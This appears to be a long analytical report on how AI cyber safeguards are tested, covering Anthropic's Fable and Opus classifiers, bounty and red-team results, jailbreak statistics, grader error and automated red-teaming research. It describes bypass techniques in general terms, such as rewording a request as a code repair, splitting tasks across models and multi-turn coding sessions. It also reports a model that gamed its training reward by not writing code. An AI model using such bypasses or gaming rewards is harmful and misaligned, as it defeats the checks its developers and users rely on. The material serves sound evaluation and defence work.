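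Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that Anthropic would reduce these errors without abandoning its aggressive approach. That is roughly what happened over the summer, although fixing the Amazon bypass first increased the errors.

The largest change came with Opus 5, which Anthropic released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its safeguards match Fable 5's, except that all users can look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 still blocks searching for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, while searching binaries is more often an offensive technique. Anthropic accepts that some people search binaries for innocent reasons.

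Judging a request by whether its file is source code or a binary is cruder than judging it by how hard the flaw is to find, but much more practical, because a classifier can usually tell the two file types apart. The file type is also some evidence about the sender, since people who maintain a program normally have its source code and attackers on commercial software often don't. It is much weaker evidence for open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

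SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Part of that drop must come from the new rule, because the number of blocks falls when a company stops trying to block a common type of request, even if its classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. The drop would help programmers, but it is weak evidence that the classifier is more accurate.

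Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, adopted the same rule. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The article also gives a figure of 85%, but for medical and biology questions. If the cyber reductions for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both start from the same Fable 5 rate, Fable 5.1 would intervene between two and three times as often as Opus 5. Anthropic confirms that Fable 5.1 intervenes more often, saying that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable.

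Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. There was also a technical case. In an internal Anthropic test on open-source programs, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each found a flaw in about four out of five trials, but they differed in exploitation, achieving the top score on 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively. If that pattern holds elsewhere, blocking the stronger models from searching for flaws withholds little that Opus 5 doesn't already provide, while blocking them from developing exploits withholds a lot. However, the test used parts of programs where crashing inputs were already known, so it may have left out the flaws that are hardest to find.

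Under the new rule for Fable 5.1, the model should accept the security review that Fable 5 refused in the Amazon case, so users wouldn't need to reword the request. Anthropic also says its current policy permits inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, which is close to the demonstration in Amazon's report. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic appears willing to provide openly most of what the bypass produced. This supports Moussouris's view that the request was ordinary defensive work.

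Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 also wrongly blocks less of the work that was always supposed to be allowed. To measure this, the company sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Because the sample includes secure coding and patching of known flaws, the new rule on finding vulnerabilities can't easily explain the whole improvement. Either the classifier became more accurate or Anthropic moved the threshold.

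Anthropic's companion test of harmful requests should help distinguish between these explanations, since a higher threshold would normally let more harmful requests through. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on it. That is reassuring about obvious attacks, but a perfect score doesn't show by how much the classifiers passed, and a small decline on harder cases could go unnoticed.

The labels in the defensive test are also limited, because the language model that sorted the sessions could judge them only by their content, as the classifiers do. If an attacker's session looked like routine maintenance, the test would count a block as a false positive. If a defender's session looked like an attack, the model would probably leave it out of the defensive sample, and a mistaken block would not appear in the results. The measured rate is therefore closer to how often the classifiers disagree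 with the language model than to how often Fable 5.1 blocks an honest person.

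## How are the safeguards tested before release?

Samples of ordinary traffic show how a classifier treats people who mostly aren't trying to fool it. Developers test it against deliberate attacks through red-teaming, in which testers have permission to try to get past the safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic brought in several security companies, UK AISI and the participants in a bug bounty, a contest that rewards successful attacks. The published account of their work describes several jailbreaks but doesn't mention the plain repair request that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch.

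### The steps of a test

The developer first chooses which behaviours the safeguards must prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts from disasters: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. Testers can't stage these, so they need smaller tasks that stand in for them. Anthropic's tasks for Fable 5, which ranged from a few actions to a long session, included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system.

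Anthropic picked tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so when a tester failed, the cause was probably the safeguards and not the model's limited ability. The drawback, as with the easy flaws in the Amazon test, is that a successful jailbreak may not unlock the abilities that only Fable 5 has.

The developer then decides what access testers get and for how long. Testers with API access can automate their attacks and try thousands of variations, which is impractical by hand. If they can also rewind a conversation after a block, they can retry one step without losing the earlier ones. Government testers have sometimes had much more access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that these testers had received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards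 and classifier data.

A test also needs a definition of a successful jailbreak. In the Fable 5 bounty, participants could use extra tools and even other AI models, as long as the tested model did all the key intellectual work. Anthropic called a jailbreak universal if it unblocked most or all cyber tasks, and task-specific otherwise.

Grading is fairly simple when a program can check a task's end state. In Anthropic's internal tests for Fable 5.1, each task runs in an isolated environment, and an automated check tests whether the attack reached its goal. Advice or partial code is harder to grade because a person or another model has to judge how much it would help an attacker.

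Finally, the developer fixes the weaknesses that testers found and tests again. In an earlier round, government red-teamers built a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods, and the company says it responded with a deeper change than a patch for that one attack. OpenAI replays jailbreaks from previous testing periods against new models to catch old weaknesses that return.

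A retest that uses only the old attack can make a fix look better than it is. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, developed a jailbreak on an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. If Anthropic had tried only the original jailbreak, it might have concluded that the new version had solved the problem.

### Testing the model and testing the product

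A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, a set of known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. The model produced one in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so these exploits were not complete attacks on Firefox. Users blocked by Fable 5's safeguards fall back to Opus 4.8, so the gap between the two models is roughly the capability the safeguards need to block.

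UK AISI runs capability tests too. Early versions of Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defenders. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests capabilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Results like these describe what an attacker might gain by defeating every safeguard, but they don't measure how hard that would be.

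Other tests keep the model's refusal training but remove the classifiers around it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 this way in Claude Code, using 61 malicious requests and 61 that the model should accept. The malicious requests included asking for malware and for code to flood a website with traffic. The acceptable ones included testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing the output of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each request ten times and had another Claude model grade the results.

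| Model | Malicious requests refused | Acceptable requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |

Mythos 5 refused more malicious requests and completed more of the legitimate work than Sonnet 4.6. It refused fewer malicious requests than Opus 4.8 but completed more of the legitimate work, so a table of refusals alone would have made it look worse. Mythos 5 failed to refuse about one malicious run in ten, in a test where nobody reworded a request after a refusal. That is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone.

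Fable 5 users should not expect the 99.64% completion rate. In the test, checking a website for vulnerabilities counts as work the model should do, but Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing for ordinary users. The model can therefore pass by helping with a request that the finished product blocks. Anthropic ran this test only on Mythos 5, so there is no completion rate for the same requests with Fable 5's classifiers on.

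### What testers found in Fable 5

Anthropic's system card describes these tests of the safeguards, all from before the launch on 9 June.

| Tester | System and access | Effort | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards; manual and automated attacks | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to offensive questions, then long agent tasks | Answers within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a malicious task, but no reliable completion |
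| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, in Claude Code; no API access or rewinding | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Complete the set tasks | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5, for verified participants; same limits | 2,000 submissions | Complete the set tasks | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5, with rewinding | Up to 400 turns per run | Complete short versions of the tasks | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
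| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak; about five on another technique | Complete the set tasks; find a universal jailbreak | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Create ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Complete the set tasks | No tasks completed; inconsistent blocking of marginal dual-use requests |
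| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | Answers to single harmful requests | No compliance |

Most of the recorded testing was done on Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, not on Fable 5. The public bounty used the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. The results are still useful evidence about Fable 5, though Anthropic acknowledges that they are indirect.

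The 100,000 attempts were also probably less thorough than they sound. They averaged one every 36 seconds over 1,000 hours, which is little time to plan a long attack. Anthropic said in its statement on the suspension that all the testers together, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards. The system card itemizes only somewhat more than 1,000 hours, nearly all from the public bounty. The rest presumably came from testers whose hours the card doesn't give.

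A bounty that pays only for success gives people little reason to keep trying when nothing works. Anthropic saw this problem in the private contest and continued the contest by paying red-teamers by the hour, partly to keep them engaged.

UK AISI and the unnamed partner both attacked the final launch safeguards. The partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests, and none worked. UK AISI developed its own jailbreak and within hours got answers to single questions, in areas that included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The results probably differed mainly because of the method, though the partner's questions may also have been more clearly harmful. A developer can train its classifiers on public jailbreaks, so a test that uses only those is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker who invents a new one.

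UK AISI's result also makes the meaning of "no universal jailbreak" less clear. Its jailbreak worked in more than one area of offensive work, but it didn't reliably get the model to finish long tasks, and Anthropic's set tasks required completion. UK AISI may have come close to a universal jailbreak if that means getting useful answers to many kinds of offensive question, but it was much further away if the model has to carry out many kinds of attack. The published summary doesn't give the share of questions that the jailbreak unlocked, so it doesn't show how close UK AISI came.

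Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They clearly didn't for single questions. For long tasks, they withstood the roughly two days of testing UK AISI had, but the institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI called its results interim and warned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during the testing.

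### Fable 5.1 and models from other developers

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The company reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, the model had found and patched the flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. The other ten involved the split requests described earlier. Six of those produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model.

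Anthropic concludes that nobody obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. That is correct by its definition, but a real attacker can also use two models, so it matters how much Fable 5.1 contributed to those four exploits. Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable 5.1. It could check this by giving them the same tasks alone, but it reports no such comparison.

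Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which also hosted the Fable 5 bounty, used an automated attacker to test Fable 5.1 on 24 code files with known vulnerabilities. The model identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, but produced no working exploits. In a separate test of 200 harmful and dual-use questions, the automated attacker got useful information for two, both dual-use.

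UK AISI did not test Fable 5.1 before release, eWeek reports. It can still look for weaknesses, but the safeguards are already in use. The institute had found a way to get answers from Fable 5 despite its safeguards, and the other outside testers published no comparable result, so its absence probably removed the hardest test.

OpenAI reports jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers. Like Anthropic's Claude Code test, this isolates the effect of training, but the prompts are deliberate attacks. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models. If these figures come from such a test, the older model was bound to do badly. Half the prompts in each fixed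 test come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognize them.

The 91.5% for Astra and the 5% for Fable 5 don't show which product is safer, because OpenAI removed its classifiers while Anthropic left them on, and the two companies used different tasks and attackers.

OpenAI's tests against attackers who adapt use a stricter score, in which the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of *n* attempts. This is closer to what a defender needs, because an attacker can fail many times and still get harmful help. If a model had a 91.5% chance of refusing each of ten independent attempts, it would refuse all ten only about 41% of the time.

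UK AISI has also tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, the model Anthropic named in its defence during the suspension. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, which produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. The experts needed about six hours, according to Digital Today. Here "universal" fairly clearly means that the jailbreak worked on every query in the set, although OpenAI chose the queries.

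The institute has found some kind of bypass in every system it has tested, but universal jailbreaks have been taking longer to find, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore useful mainly if it includes how long skilled people searched.

Outsiders can do little to check the companies' own figures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outside researchers could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. It found similar limitations in the OpenAI and Google system cards it reviewed. Those findings concern benchmarks, but safeguard tests have much the same problem. Anthropic describes its attack tasks only in general terms, partly because a full description could help attackers.

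### What "no universal jailbreak found" can show

A run of failures does put a limit on how often an attack succeeds, under some assumptions. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

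The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

The private Fable 5 bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The contest might have had no successes even if the true rate were about one in 670. At that rate, an attacker who sent another 2,000 submissions would expect three successes. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero.

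Testers can only show that a jailbreak is universal by trying the same technique on many tasks. For the formula to cover universal jailbreaks in the public bounty, *n* has to be the number of different techniques they tried this way. Nobody has published that number, but it must be much smaller than 100,000, so the bounty results don't show that universal jailbreaks work in less than 0.003% of attempts.

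The private bounty has a similar problem because its submissions weren't independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people each had one idea and submitted 50 slight variations of it. If all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the contest tested only 40 ideas. The upper bound is then 3/40, or 7.5%, which is 50 times the 0.15% bound for 2,000 independent submissions.

Attackers also improve as they learn from their failures, so *p* isn't constant. UK AISI went from single answers to several steps of an agent task in about two days. Early failures are a poor guide to the success rate of a later attack that builds on them. Once someone has a working jailbreak, they can reuse it, and later attempts may nearly always succeed. The effort and skill needed to find the first jailbreak are therefore more informative than an average success rate. Anthropic accepts this in principle,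 since it says it measures the effort, expertise and number of attempts an attacker needs.

Unlike the bounty participants, real attackers may also have API access and be able to rewind after a block. They could then try many more variations, although Anthropic might notice the account and close it.

Even if the attempts are perfectly independent, the bound covers only the kind of attempt that testers made. If nobody tried to draw out a behaviour, *n* is zero and the chance of seeing no successes is 100% whatever *p* is, so the test rules out no value of *p*. For example, two thousand failed attempts at the attacks in the task list don't limit the chance that "fix this code" will produce a patch.

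### Why nobody reported the repair request

One possible explanation is that testers were looking for something bigger. Anthropic based most of the red-teaming on its list of offensive tasks and was especially interested in universal jailbreaks. A tester who obtained a patch for a vulnerable file had not completed any of the listed tasks and probably had nothing to submit to the bounty. The rules also required the model to do all the key intellectual work, so such a submission would have been even weaker if people did the last steps by hand, as in Moussouris's account of the Amazon test.

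Another possibility is that a tester reported a repair and a grader scored it as harmless. The policy that Anthropic published after the suspension would suggest that score for an easy flaw. In the review of Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1, Anthropic set aside one reported break because the model had only found and patched a flaw. That review took place under a later rule that lets all users look for flaws in source code, so it doesn't prove that graders would have done the same in May or June. It does make it quite likely, because Anthropic also described the Amazon result as routine defensive work.

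Anthropic may also have known about the weakness and accepted it, and it certainly expected narrow jailbreaks. The system card, published on launch day, says that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and some of its findings are similar to Amazon's. Both successes in the public bounty involved simpler, more dual-use tasks, and testers achieved them by reframing the particular question or adding software around the model. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently. UK AISI obtained answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, nominally a more serious result than a set of patches for mostly easy flaws.

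Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that rewording could get some borderline help past the safeguards. Nothing in the record shows that it knew about the repair request in particular. If it had, it could have said on 12 June that it had already examined the behaviour and judged it harmless, which would have been a strong defence. Instead, in its statement that evening, Anthropic described reviewing a report and checking what other models could do. It then trained a new classifier to block the technique, which would be an odd response to something it had deliberately allowed, though the government's pressure could explain the change.

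The evidence best supports the first two explanations together. The task list steered testers towards complete attacks, and the grading rules gave them little reason to report anything less. This could have happened without anyone being careless, since a patch for an easy flaw is probably harmless, and a contest that rewarded every reworded coding request would make the serious findings hard to spot. It is also possible that a tester reported the repair request and Anthropic left it out of the system card as too minor.

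The test suggested earlier for disguised requests, which changes only a request's wording, would probably have caught the problem. If the safeguards blocked a security review of a file but allowed a repair of the same file, testers could report the inconsistency without obtaining an exploit or deciding whether the patch was harmful. Anthropic could then have decided before launch whether to block the repair or allow the review.

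## What do benchmarks and automated tests measure?

A test like that needs few experts once someone has written the tasks. A program can send a model both wordings of the request for thousands of files, and another can grade the answers. Much of the published research on code-generation models works this way. Some researchers use benchmarks, fixed lists of requests that anyone can run on any model. Others build automated red-teamers, programs that write their own requests and revise the ones that fail. Both groups usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an answer graded harmful.

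### How the grader changes the score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers want to know whether an expert applying the rules would call an answer harmful, but they record the verdict of a grader, usually a program, that stands in for the expert.

Automated test results can differ greatly from how a model actually behaved. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks. When the researchers read the answers, they found that most were refusals. The grader had been searching for a harmful phrase, and the refusals quoted it. The paper estimates that simple graders that look for telltale words flag about 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones.

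Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 50 of them draw out a harmful answer, a true success rate of 5%. The grader flags 45 of those 50, but also 285 of the 950 harmless answers. The tester reports 330 successes, or 33%, and only about one in seven is real. In general:

reported rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.3 × (1 − true rate) = 0.3 + 0.6 × true rate

With this grader, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a reported harmful-answer rate of 30%. If a developer halved the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate would fall only from 36% to 33%.

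Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, but a small change in those error rates changes the answer a lot. If the grader flagged 32% of harmless answers instead of 30%, a reported rate of 33% would mean a true rate of under 2%.

Better graders also disagree. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four graders the same 596 human-labelled answers. One was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, trained for this job. The others were small general-purpose language models prompted to act as graders. The first column of figures below is calculated from the error rates Gao reports.

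| Grader | Answers graded harmful | Truly harmful answers caught | Flagged answers that were truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 89% |

The same answers could make an attack look highly effective or show that it hardly ever works, depending on the grader. Larger models would probably grade better than these three, whose instructions Gao did not tune. The HarmBench classifier may also look better here than it would on other answers, since its developers assembled these 596 to validate it.

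Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, very close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-3B it makes the result slightly less accurate, because that model's main error is missing harmful answers. The correction also doesn't transfer to other tests, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If only 5% of the answers had been harmful and the error rates had stayed the same, the HarmBench classifier's precision would have been about 24%.

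Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Many researchers let an attack try repeatedly and count it as a success if the grader flags any of the answers. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. After 100 tries on a perfectly safe model, the chance of at least one "success" is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of effect in practice. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the grader's precision.

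Researchers often take their definition of a successful attack from earlier work without stating it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or grading prompt. It also ran eight graders on the same answers. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust.

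Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical example. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Red-teaming papers make similar comparisons when they allow one attack more tries than another.

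The score of the Amazon test would also depend on how success is defined. The repair request succeeded if success means getting past the refusal, but by Anthropic's account it failed if success means getting an exploit that weaker models could not have written.

### The work a model should not refuse

Like a classifier's block rate, an attack success rate means little without the share of legitimate requests that the model still completes.

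In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) applied SafeCoder, an earlier method for teaching models to write secure code, to an open model with 14 billion parameters. On one security benchmark, the share of secure code rose from 40% to 98%. But the model answered only 26% of a set of harmless requests that sounded like cyberattacks, down from 90%, and it solved far fewer ordinary programming problems.

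PurpCode, their own training method, aims to avoid this and covers both insecure code and help with attacks. In the first stage, which used about 32,000 requests, the researchers gave a model safety rules and notes on the flaws each request was likely to bring out. The model wrote several answers to each request, with its reasoning. The researchers kept the answers that passed automatic checks and trained the model on them, so that it would learn to recall the rules unprompted.

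The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. It used about 143,000 requests. Amazon's CodeGuru program checked the code for known types of security flaws. A language model checked whether the answer helped with an attack. Other checks ran the code on ordinary programming problems and tested whether the model would still answer basic security questions.

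During this stage, the model learned to avoid writing code, because CodeGuru never finds a flaw in an answer without code, so such answers always counted as secure. The researchers then gave full reward on those tasks only for secure code, and 0.8 for a refusal. They kept some reward for refusing because some of the requests were malicious.

The table shows their controlled comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

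| Test | Before training | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Secure code, in a test that also runs it (CWEval, Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| Safe answers to requests for attack help (CyberSecEval MITRE) | 99.1 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| Harmless cyber requests answered (CyberSecEval FRR) | 90.1 | 26.3 | 97.9 |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.4 |
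| Programming problems solved (MBPP+) | 68.5 | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Over-refusal fell, and coding ability hardly changed. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model write safer code without making it much less useful.

The security gain is harder to judge. It was very large on CodeLMSec but only four points on CWEval, which tests both whether the code works and whether it is secure. Part of the gain may therefore come from code that avoids the patterns an analysis program flags, without being much safer as working software. However, CodeLMSec uses a different analysis program from CodeGuru, which was used in training, so the model didn't just learn to avoid the patterns CodeGuru flags.

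On requests for attack help, the trained model did slightly worse than before, with unsafe answers rising from about 9 to 38 on the benchmark's 1,000 tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to randomness and report a small improvement in their larger model. Chance in the choice of tasks would not normally produce a rise this large, but a second training run might still give a different result.

The larger model, PurpCode-32B, gave safe answers to 98.2% of red-team conversations seeking help with attacks, compared with 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. University teams had written those conversations to defeat a smaller version of PurpCode, which should have made the test harder for PurpCode than for other models. But the grader applied the same rules Liu and colleagues used in training. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

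### How an automated red-teamer works

In automated red-teaming, one model proposes a request, the target model answers, a grader scores the answer, and the score guides the next request. In some systems the score only changes the next message, while in others it also trains the proposing model, which gets better at attacking in general.

*REDCODER* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack model that tries to get another model to write insecure code over a conversation of up to five turns. To create it, the researchers had one language model attack another that was protected by a safety classifier, and CodeGuru graded each conversation. They then trained a small open model on 2,098 successful conversations. They also had a language model compare failed attempts with later successes and store the lessons, which the attack model looks up during a conversation.

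One study used 170 tasks covering 43 types of security flaw. Four small open models (CodeLlama, CodeGemma, Qwen2.5-Coder and a version of DeepSeek-R1) produced flawed code in 39% to 65% of conversations, compared with 9% to 24% when the researchers simply gave them the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only commercial model in the study, did so in 43% of conversations.

CodeGuru seems to have been a reasonable grader. A doctoral student checked 20 conversations by hand and reached the same result on 18. In the other two, the student found flaws that CodeGuru had missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher, though 20 conversations is a small sample.

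It is less clear who would suffer the harm. The person steering the conversation also receives the flawed code, and many of the tasks openly describe the flaw they want. A lecturer preparing an exercise might ask for the same thing. RedCoder shows how far a conversation can lower the quality of a model's code, but its success rate doesn't measure help with cyberattacks.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents with RedCodeAgent, a system that stores past successes, chooses among several existing attack tools and reads the grader's explanation after each failure. In the main test of 810 cases, the target agent works in a sealed-off environment, and a script checks what happened there, for example whether a file is gone. Each attempt therefore ends with the agent refusing, trying and failing, or succeeding. The table gives percentages for the plain requests and for those RedCodeAgent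 reworked.

| Target agent | Plain: succeeded | Plain: refused | RedCodeAgent: succeeded | RedCodeAgent: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5 | 14.7 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| ReAct | 56.7 | 11.4 | 75.9 | 3.0 |
| Cursor | 62.6 | 7.0 | 72.7 | 4.1 |
| Codeium | 61.0 | 5.9 | 69.9 | 4.3 |
| MetaGPT | 25.0 | 2.5 | 45.6 | 0.1 |

MetaGPT had the lowest success rate, which would make it the safest agent by that measure alone, but it also refused the fewest requests. In nearly three-quarters of the plain attempts, it neither refused nor succeeded. Its success rate was low because it failed at the tasks, and a more capable model in the same agent could have turned many of those failures into successes without any change in its safeguards.

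Plain requests already succeeded about 60% of the time on Cursor and Codeium, two commercial products, and RedCodeAgent's attack raised that rate by roughly ten percentage points.

Guo and colleagues also used RMCbench, a set of 182 requests for malicious code, on which RedCodeAgent raised the success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter from 19% to 70%. Here the grader only matched keywords and counted anything that didn't look like a refusal as a success, so the success and refusal rates add up to 100% in every result. The increase shows that OpenCodeInterpreter refused much less often, but not that it wrote working malware.

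### When the tester learns to ask for something harmless

An automated red-teamer gets better at whatever its grader rewards. If the grader defines harm poorly, the red-teamer may learn to meet that definition without obtaining anything harmful.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the chip company NVIDIA in which researchers trained a model to make other models write malware. Their grader checked only whether the answer contained code, because telling malware from legitimate software automatically is close to impossible. The attacking model sometimes made vague requests for a security-related script. The targets often responded with code, and the attacking model was rewarded. A network administrator could have sent the same request and received the same useful answer.

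A high success rate from such a test would suggest a weak safeguard even though the tested models had often behaved correctly. If a developer then trained a model to refuse those requests, the apparent success rate would fall, but honest programmers would lose help.

The researchers largely avoided the problem in their main experiment. They trained the attacker on 15 different goals, gave it detailed instructions for each attempt and had a language model grade the answers against five yes-or-no questions written for each goal. They found no significant examples of this kind of shortcut. The best attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on the goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training.

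On six goals the attacker had not seen, including malware, its success rate was 29%, up from 21%. The researchers graded these goals differently, using programs that search for fixed patterns, so the drop from 85% to 29% doesn't show how much worse the attacker was at unfamiliar goals. The programs missed some real successes because they sometimes failed to recognize Python code and had no patterns for some other languages. They also counted some false successes.

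Padmakumar and colleagues describe another kind of answer that simple grading can't handle. A target sometimes refused the exact request but provided code for part of it, leaving out what it considered the malicious component. Such an answer could be a good compromise or could supply most of a weapon, depending on how hard the missing part is to write, and they say that anyone but a security expert would struggle to judge this. Much the same question applies to the patch in the Amazon case.

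### One request or a whole session

Many benchmarks send one request and grade one answer, which can hide large differences in how models respond to attacks spread over several turns. When Liu and colleagues sent plain requests for attack help, Qwen3-235B gave safe answers to 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 to 95.7%. Under an automated multi-turn attack, Sonnet 4's rate hardly changed, at 95.1%, while Qwen3-235B's fell to 54.1%. PurpCode-32B's rate also fell, from 99.8% to 87.8%, probably because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests.

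More recent models can differ just as sharply between settings. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute in London tested the same 204 harmful prompts on four models in two settings. The prompts succeeded in 8 of 816 trials when given directly and in all 816 when given inside an ordinary multi-step coding session. The researchers used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all through GitHub Copilot, between April and June 2026.

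The grading was stricter than in most of the studies above. Two experts confirmed each success, and an answer counted only if it was specific and usable and did what the prompt asked. False alarms like those in *Agentic Security* therefore can't explain the difference. The experts did not assess how much more an attacker would gain from the answers than from searching the web.

Of the 204 prompts, 78 asked for harmful programming, and the rest came from general collections covering other kinds of harm. According to Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code*, direct requests succeeded in 8 of 312 trials (2.6%) with the programming prompts and in none of 504 with the general prompts. Even in direct chat, the models were slightly less reliable at refusing requests for harmful code than for other harmful content.

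Kumar and Maple also tried presenting each prompt as a single request to fix code, and again got 8 successes out of 816. This doesn't conflict with the Amazon result, because Kumar and Maple's prompts asked for something harmful however they were framed, while the Amazon researchers asked only for a patch.

All the multi-step sessions followed one fixed script, so the 816 successes are strong evidence that a single technique works across many prompts and several models. This is close to what Anthropic means by a universal jailbreak. The successes give little evidence of how long an attacker would need to find such a technique. The study also left out Fable 5, whose classifiers assess whole conversations, so its results don't show whether that kind of safeguard would have stopped the sessions.

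### Detecting harm across a session

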